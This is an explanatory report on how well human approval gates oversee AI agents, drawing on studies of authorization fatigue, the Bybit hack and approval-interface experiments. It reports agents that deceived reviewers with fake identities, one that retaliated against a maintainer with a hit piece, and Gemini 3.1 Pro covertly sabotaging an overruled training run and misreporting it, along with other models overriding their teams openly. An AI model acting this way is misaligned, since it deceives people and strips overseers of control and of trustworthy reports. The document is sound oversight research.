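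In the experiments, telling Mythos 5 the truth rarely stopped it. This weakens the case for an obvious remedy, making sure an agent knows whether it is in a test or the real world. The evidence does not prove that Mythos 5 knew it was deceiving a person in July. Its answers changed depending on how the question came up, so it may not have had one settled belief.

These findings rely heavily on the model's own answers and written reasoning. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for independent review. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

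#### Other models in similar situations

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for the other four models.

Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 6%. It often ran out of room to continue, so both figures could be higher in longer runs.

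Low rates can have causes other than scruples. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, so it might behave differently where those are smaller. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more encouraging. However, Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

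GPT-6 Astra's 32% is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, the model wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It may act differently when it believes the people are real, although the Mythos 5 experiments are a reason not to assume it will.

### Two years and 34 hours

The two campaigns used the same trick on very different schedules.

| | XZ Utils | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 28 months from first patch to backdoored release | 34.5 hours on the timeline that Willison reproduces |
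| Cost to the attacker | More than two years of skilled work, much of it useful to the project | The computing time of one agent; AISI gave no price |
| Identities | Jia Tan and at least three apparent supporters, plus more accounts in 2024 | Two GitHub accounts, plus invented names in emails |
| What the supporters asked for | A new maintainer, then a quick update by Debian | One merge |
| Who noticed | An engineer investigating a technical problem | A student looking for projects to work on |
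| Result | The attacker became a maintainer and released the backdoor | The developer rejected the change |

Jia Tan's supporters were effective partly because they had little to prove. Collin could see that Jia Tan's patches were good, and the supporters only had to make him feel that a change was overdue. "Lena Brandt", by contrast, had to contradict a specific warning that anyone with the right tools could check. The agent also had no history with the project, so the developer had no reason to trust its word over Demir's.

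One failure doesn't show that agents are bad at this. An attacker who spends two years on a single project needs its approval, but one who spends a day and a half of computing time can approach many projects at once and still succeed after many refusals. Reuters quotes Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher in software supply-chain security, who expects agents to increase the scale of such attempts dramatically. Chance discoveries by people like Freund and Demir won't increase at the same rate.

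Known cases also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they exclude any campaign that worked and went unnoticed. Both of these cases were discovered because somebody examined the software or the code, not because anybody first noticed that the supporters were fake.

### Earning a good name quickly

The agent that attacked myNetwork had no record of good work like Jia Tan's. In February 2026, the security company Socket described an agent that was building one. An account named Kai Gritun had opened about a hundred pull requests in its first two weeks on GitHub, and maintainers had merged some of them, including some in widely used developer tools. Its GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an AI agent. One maintainer found out when the agent emailed to offer its services and introduced itself as an AI.

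Nobody found malicious code in those changes, and the agent seems to have been looking for paid work. Its contributions may have been as useful as they looked. The maintainers didn't know who had written the code, but that alone doesn't make their approvals manufactured, since the changes went through ordinary review.

The record could later help get malicious code approved. A maintainer who sees that a contributor has merged changes in twenty respected projects may review the next change more quickly, assuming that such a history takes a person months to earn. An agent can earn it in days, and so can a hundred agents. A crowd of supporters with histories like that would be much more convincing than "Lena Brandt", whose account had no such history.

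### Punishing a maintainer who says no

Pressure can also come after a refusal. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. His account, "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me", explains that matplotlib requires a human who understands each AI-written change and had set this simple task aside for people learning to contribute.

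The agent responded by searching Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and publishing a blog post that attacked him by name. It accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. The proposed code was apparently harmless, but Shambaugh described the post as an influence operation against someone who controls what enters the software supply chain, because it tried to force a change through by damaging his reputation. He worried that a future employer's chatbot might find the post and take it seriously.

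Matplotlib did not merge the change, but the agent attracted some real supporters. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post and not his. A check for sockpuppets would not have caught these commenters because they were independent of the agent, but they based their opinion on its version of events.

According to the blog AI Weirdness, someone claiming to run the agent denied, six days after the attack, having told it to write such posts. This person also shared the text that set out the agent's character and duties, which was not obviously hostile. If this account is true, no one intended the agent to attack a maintainer, and Shambaugh could not have known whom to complain to while it was happening.

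## Why do people approve requests they should refuse?

An agent can get approval without fake supporters if the person deciding barely looks at its requests. By the time a coding agent asks to run its fiftieth command of the afternoon, the user has approved forty-nine without anything going wrong. Authorization fatigue comes from reactions that are each fairly sensible. People stop noticing a message they see all day, expect requests to be safe because nearly all of them are, and know that refusing will delay their work.

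### Repeated prompts fade into the background

Habituation is the psychological term for a weakening response to something repeated. Research on security warnings documented it long before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues describe studies which found that Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and other work which found that people pay less attention to security warnings the more they see. People are likely to habituate to approval prompts too, since the prompts look alike and nearly always get the same answer.

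Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were judging themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were always similar.

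Most respondents (76.6%) also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Even if habituation makes them skim routine requests, they might still stop at dangerous ones, but only if they notice the danger before deciding whether to read the request properly.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to report often approving at least one kind without close review (61%) as those who did not (67%).

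Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, but the result is discouraging for companies that hope to fix the problem with brief training. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because they were completed suspiciously fast.

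### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Approvers are looking for something that is rarely there, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and that training does not remove it.

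Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain the misses with signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they call something a target. Rarity mainly raises the criterion, so people may miss a target even though they can still see the difference.

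When an agent proposes a slightly odd command, the command may be dangerous or the agent may have an ordinary reason for it. The user supervising the agent would stop and check if half of all commands were dangerous, but if only one in a thousand is, the user assumes the reason is ordinary and is nearly always right.

In several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been correct. Users of agents get a crude version of this feedback. When they approve a request, the work continues and nothing breaks, so approving seems to have been right.

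### Refusing takes more work than approving

Approving a request takes one click and lets the agent continue. Refusing it sensibly means reading the command, working out what it would do and perhaps telling the agent what to do instead. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything.

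Rough arithmetic shows why users behave this way. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Even if careful reading always worked, a user would have to read for about 55 hours to find each dangerous request. That is too much reading for someone whose worst likely loss is an afternoon's work. An employer that could lose a customer database may consider it worthwhile, but the user has to do the reading.

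Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. He felt it had found a way around him. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, and the new route may be acceptable, but he could not tell whether this one was.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already turned off.

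Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to make a proper decision, with some reports involving both. Most of these users had turned the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

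The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem because closer attention might not have helped. A prompt usually shows a command but not its effects. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script. We can't tell from public reports how often any of this happens, because few people post about sessions in which they lost no files.

### Asking until someone says yes

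Attackers exploited this kind of fatigue before coding agents became common. In September 2022, someone broke into the ride-hailing company Uber using a contractor's password, probably bought from criminals. Each login attempt also sent the contractor a request, which had to be approved before the attacker could get in. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker kept trying to log in, and the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and some internal tools.

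The contractor refused most of the requests, but the attacker needed only one approval. If a person has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each request, and each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one of 50 requests is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. That chance would be higher if the person grew irritated as the requests continued, and lower if they grew suspicious.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls the technique "MFA fatigue", after multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) explains that some people accept out of annoyance or by accident, while others assume that one of the requests must be real. It recommends number matching, in which the login screen shows a number the user must type into the phone app. Someone who isn't looking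 at the login screen doesn't have the number, so sending more requests achieves little. CISA considers this an interim measure for organizations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

Number matching would help less with agents. It works for logins because the rightful user can't see the number when an attacker starts the login. Someone using a coding agent started the session themselves, so they would have the number for every request, harmful or not. A closer equivalent would make the user type a detail of the consequence, such as the name of the database that a command would delete. But users would start typing even that out of habit if the agent asked for it thirty times a day.

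CISA also tells organizations to investigate refused login requests, because a refusal may mean that somebody has stolen a password. This advice is easier to apply to AI agents. A permission system could pause an agent after several refusals until someone finds out why it keeps asking.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

The 86% miss rate among Anthropic's testers comes from a 2026 experiment. The company hired professionals through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

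Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's approval classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been hard for people to catch too, which makes a tired human a weak backup. As Willison pointed out, the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

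The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits authorization fatigue, but fatigue within a session accounts for little of the overall miss rate, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have brought habits from their normal work, or not expected a research study to contain a trap.

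Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

#### How far the result carries over

The main weakness is that the testers had nothing to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and a destructive command in a test environment destroys nothing of value. Some may have approved a command they would have refused on their own computer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives this worry some support, since it found that motivated people were less prone to miss targets because they were rare. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Having something to lose doesn't guarantee care either. For six of the seven kinds of action in Wu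 and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

Anthropic also has less direct evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic was making a case for its own product.

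Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether about one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester is careful about one time in seven. If some people are reliably careful, an employer could choose them as approvers. If lapses are random, adding a second, independent approver would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from 13.6% to only about 25%.

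People can do much better when dangerous requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The requests were also few and in plain language, so the rarity of danger can't explain the whole difference from Anthropic's testers.

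### People do reject plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans, so they are evidently willing to say no. They see a plan before the agent has done the work, so rejecting it wastes little work and may prevent hours of effort in the wrong direction. They are also judging whether the plan matches what they want, which they know well.

This fits what developers told Wu and colleagues about why they interrupt agents. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

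The contrast is a good argument for asking people about the direction of the work rather than every step. It is weaker evidence that they would spot danger in a plan, since a user may reject a plan just because it is too complicated. A sensible plan can also lead to a harmful command that was not in the plan.

#### Fewer questions

Asking less often might leave people with more attention for each request. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulated reviewer and 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewer made no mistakes until the number of requests reached a set capacity. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points per request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 42%, when the system sent the reviewer 64% of all actions. The share was 57% when the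 system sent every action.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Even so, a pointless request uses up attention that a reviewer may need for a later one. But the model starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% when fresh. If real users resemble those testers, keeping them fresh would help but still leave most of the danger undetected.

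Yan's experiment suggests that asking people fewer of the same questions won't automatically get better answers. In one version, a model handled eight safe actions by itself and sent only the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among those who answered all 18 prompts. In another version, participants wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask", saw an average of about 11 prompts, and approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so the study doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help over a full working day.

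Zhong and colleagues also changed what the user is asked to approve. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their effect on the files. It interrupts the user only for access that nobody could undo, such as reading a secret. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in eight of them the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the system still held them for review. The user could then have refused them, though the result doesn't show that a tired user would have.

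### What an approval is worth

An approval is useful evidence of safety only if the approver treats dangerous and safe requests differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, makes this precise:

**odds of danger after approval = odds of danger before × P(approve if dangerous) ÷ P(approve if safe)**

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Suppose that people approve 97% of safe ones and that one request in 100 is dangerous. The odds of danger before approval are 1 to 99. Approval multiplies those odds by 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89, so an approved request has about a 0.89% chance of being dangerous, roughly a tenth less than the original 1%.

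At these rates, 100 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the approver allows about 86 of them and refuses about 14. Of the 9,900 safe requests, the approver allows about 9,603 and refuses about 297, so refusals annoy the user more often than they prevent damage.

The 86.4% approval rate comes from paid testers, while the 97% is the overall approval rate of real users, used here on the assumption that nearly all of their prompts are safe. The testers may have approved safe commands at a higher or lower rate. The 1% starting risk is only an example. The result therefore illustrates how little an approval can mean, but it is not an estimate for any particular company.

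The formula also shows that we can't judge an approver only by the share of dangerous requests they refuse. Someone who decides by flipping a coin blocks half of the dangerous requests but also half of the safe ones, so their approval carries no information about whether a request is safe. To cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% while still approving 97% of safe requests, an approver would have to catch about 90% of the dangerous ones.

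The timing of a request also matters. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the risk after approval is about 0.98%, almost the same as with no review. An agent that controls how many requests come before a harmful one can therefore make a real approval nearly useless without forging anything.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

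A break can relieve fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in a slower way that a break won't repair. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator then has to step in only in rare and difficult cases, and is badly prepared for them.

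A programmer who has stopped writing code may gradually get worse at judging it. They also know less about the project, because the agent made most of the recent decisions. Both make it harder to tell which of the agent's requests they should refuse.

Anthropic's experiment can't test for skill loss, because a single session is too short to cause it. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation, people's accounts of their own experience, and other uses of AI. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. This evidence makes skill loss plausible for people who approve agents' actions, but it doesn't show how fast it happens or how much it adds to their miss rate.

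People learned to judge search results, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that they may not adapt to agents in the same way, because a search engine only returns something to read, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that is already running. The surveys suggest that some people do adapt, but often by paying less attention.

Inattentive approvers can become attentive again at the right moment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that programmers who often missed silent defects readily noticed faulty work when a failure was visible. Approvers may therefore read a request much more carefully when something unusual has happened than when it is the fiftieth routine prompt. But the system has to detect when to ask, and a harmful command that looks routine gives it no obvious cue.

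Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with this reply, and recommend grouping related actions into one review and asking for explicit verification before consequential steps. Better timing can restore a reviewer's attention, but not knowledge the reviewer has lost or never had. The researchers doubt that any interface can make up for long sessions or missing expertise, so they also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI.

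They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether the reviewer still catches them. Research on searching for rare targets is not very encouraging about this as a cure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and those bursts also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

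Planted errors are more promising as a way to measure how often approvers miss mistakes. Anthropic's experiment was essentially one such test, and an employer could run a similar one on its own approvers. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

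## How much does the decision depend on what the agent shows?

Even a rested and skilled approver can approve the wrong thing if the screen shows something other than what will happen. The most expensive example so far did not involve AI. On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a scheduled transfer between two of the company's own wallets. They were actually signing over control of one of the wallets, and thieves took about $1.5 billion from it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

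### Three signatures and one false screen

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit required at least three people to sign such a transfer. The signers used approval software from another company. Attackers had broken into the computer of one of that company's developers and altered the software so that Bybit's signers would see the transfer they expected, while it kept working normally for everyone else. In a statement the same day, Bybit (2025) said the attack had "masked the signing interface".

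The signers also had to confirm the transaction in their own wallets, which would have received the real details. But those details were in a form that people can't easily read, and Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the web page.

Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest signer. If each of three people would wrongly approve a bad transfer 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time (0.2<sup>3</sup>). At Bybit, everyone relied on the same false screen, so their mistakes were not independent, and a fourth signer looking at that screen would probably have signed too.

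Most of the remedies experts suggested afterward involve a second source of information. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* lists a preview of where the money would go, a check of the raw transaction outside the approval software, and a delay on large withdrawals. Rivas and colleagues add that an internal service could have compared each transaction with rules set in advance. Any of these might have stopped the theft without requiring the signers to be more attentive.

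*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that with coding agents, too, the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

### Do people notice when an agent deceives them?

Bybit's signers had little reason to doubt their screen. People who use AI agents might be more suspicious, because they have heard that agents make mistakes. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people, most of whom used AI models often. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email and comparing taxi fares. In the taxi task, the agent added $10 to one company's fare so that its rival looked cheaper.

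In the group that saw only a general disclaimer at the start, participants noticed an attack 8.6% of the time and correctly described it 2.7% of the time. Participants counted as noticing if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked afterward whether anything had seemed unusual. The difference matters at an approval gate, where an approver with a vague doubt may hesitate but won't know what to check.

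Li and colleagues describe these figures as shares of participants, but the figures match their totals only if they are shares of tasks. Across all the groups, 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed an attack in at least one of their three tasks, which is still low but better than 8.6% suggests.

Technical expertise gave people no visible advantage in spotting a compromised agent. In the disclaimer group, people with advanced computing or coding skills noticed 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's output and trust its process. However, the gap between experts and others is small enough to be chance.

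#### Warnings that interrupt

Participants noticed more attacks when the warnings were harder to ignore. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. The share who could describe the attack rose to 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of the disclaimer group remembered seeing the disclaimer.

The alert worked best where people could check the output quickly. It raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the taxi task, where people had to work out the fares to check the output. The alert also requires a system that can tell when output is suspicious, and if that system were reliable, it might as well block the action.

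Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, especially if they had seen one of the two stronger warnings. Some said the alerts made the system feel safer. A prompt to review carefully may therefore reassure people who haven't done so.

The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall result, because the researchers report assigning about 100 people to each warning but list groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results. The rates show how little people infer about an agent's conduct from the work it hands over. They are not miss rates, because participants did not have to approve or refuse a specific action.

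### Clearer traces and more confident mistakes

If an agent's output reveals so little, an obvious remedy is to show how the agent produced it. Many agents show a trace, a running account of their plans and actions, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of traces from an agent that searched the web and carried out tasks there. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

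In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. The agent often failed to find the youth price and used an estimate, which only half of the affected participants noticed. They found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent misreads a price. The tasks differed between the designs, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty.

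For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this new interface with the original one:

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster but did not find more of them. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy rose slightly because they no longer rejected right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in that decision than before. With only 12 participants, the effects on speed and confidence are uncertain, though the rise in confidence is large.

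The new interface's green check marks probably contributed. They appeared beside every requirement that the agent's trace reported as complete, even when the trace was wrong. The marks made the agent's claims easier to read but did not verify them independently. Many products summarize an agent's work in a similar way. Helping approvers decide faster and more confidently is not much of an improvement if they still make the same mistakes.

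### A routine report and three questions

The agents so far have been mistaken or hijacked, but an agent that disagrees with its instructions can also use its report to hide what it did. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated this in a scenario set at an AI company. The agent was the main assistant on a fictional research project and had objected to a planned training run meant to remove certain internal features from a model. The project lead overruled it and said the decision was final.

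In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the run so that it removed nothing. The agent then reported that the run had completed successfully, with no operational errors. Each statement could pass as true, since the program had run without crashing. The team would have released the model believing that it included the approved change.

Before release, the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved package, whether the summary had left out any local changes, and whether the release owner should treat this as the run the team had reviewed. The agent then admitted what it had done, and later wrote that the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

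Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. In a disclosed intervention, the agent blocked or changed the run without permission but told the team.

| Model | Covert sabotage | Disclosed intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 of 20 |
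| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

Most of the models would override the team at least occasionally, but almost all said so, which gives the approver a chance to respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, but the scenario may exaggerate the difference. The researchers were looking for a scenario that produced bad behavior, and they refined this one largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the run in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion doesn't obviously explain the sabotage.

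The three questions are worth copying. An agent can answer "Did everything go well?" with a summary, but when asked whether the run used the approved package, it must either admit the change or lie. Some models that will omit a fact may be reluctant to deny it. But one transcript can't show how often this works, and in the experiments on unreported failures, agents sometimes wrote a document themselves and presented it as a download. The questions are safer if the approver can check the answers against a record, here a record of which package the run loaded and what the agent had changed beforehand.

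### Four versions of the same request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four ways of presenting a request and, unlike the studies above, measured approvals. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

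Nothing in this request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient. The approver can see the problem only by connecting the file to its contents and the contents to the user's restriction. The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers for the study through social media. Each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The most basic interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the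 researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect above the approval buttons.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
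| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Similar people reviewing the same requests approved more than twice as many harmful ones when they saw the short description as when they saw the ledger. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The third interface added both the user's restriction and the log, so the study can't show which helped more.

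The benefit of organizing the facts is much less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference or done slight harm. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

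Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 110 of 120 with the short description to 103 with the ledger. People becoming more suspicious of every request could therefore explain some of the drop in harmful approvals, but not most of it. By the formula from the previous section, an approval multiplies the odds of danger by 0.60 (0.550 ÷ 0.917) with the short description and by 0.28 (0.242 ÷ 0.858) with the ledger. If one request in 100 were dangerous, the risk after approval would be about 0.6% with the short description and 0.28% with the ledger.

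Those figures are too optimistic for ordinary work. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which kept people alert, and nobody had to answer more than a dozen after the practice rounds. Approvers who are tired and rarely see a harmful request, like the paid testers who let through 86% of planted commands, may barely glance at a better screen. The ledger also took twice as long to use as the short description, which would add about 14 minutes over 50 requests. People might well be tempted to turn the prompts off to save that time.

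The ledger did not help in the most tangled cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 harmful requests whether they used the ledger or the log. The researchers suspect that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation instead.

### What the approver should see

These experiments support several rules for an approval screen, though some have better evidence than others.

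The evidence should come from a recorder that the agent cannot write to. The ledger's monitor logs the commands an agent issues and what they do, without relying on the agent's description of its work. The record has to include earlier steps, because in the simulated training run the job's own logs looked normal, and only a record of what the agent did before the job started would have exposed the change.

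In a separate test without human participants, the monitor caught 86.2% of cumulative violations when it had a complete record, but only 63.8% when the record had gaps. Many workplaces will be closer to the second case, because agents use tools from several companies, and not all of them report what happened.

The screen should also repeat the user's own restriction word for word, such as "summary totals only", rather than give a general warning about sensitive data. Someone who gave an instruction two hours ago may not remember it exactly, and a colleague approving the request may never have seen it. When the monitor was prevented from comparing actions with the user's restriction, it caught only 37.5% of cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

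This rule works only if somebody has stated the restriction. The engineer at the online shop asked for a faster checkout page and never said to keep the check on discount codes, so repeating the request would not have helped the colleague see that anything was wrong.

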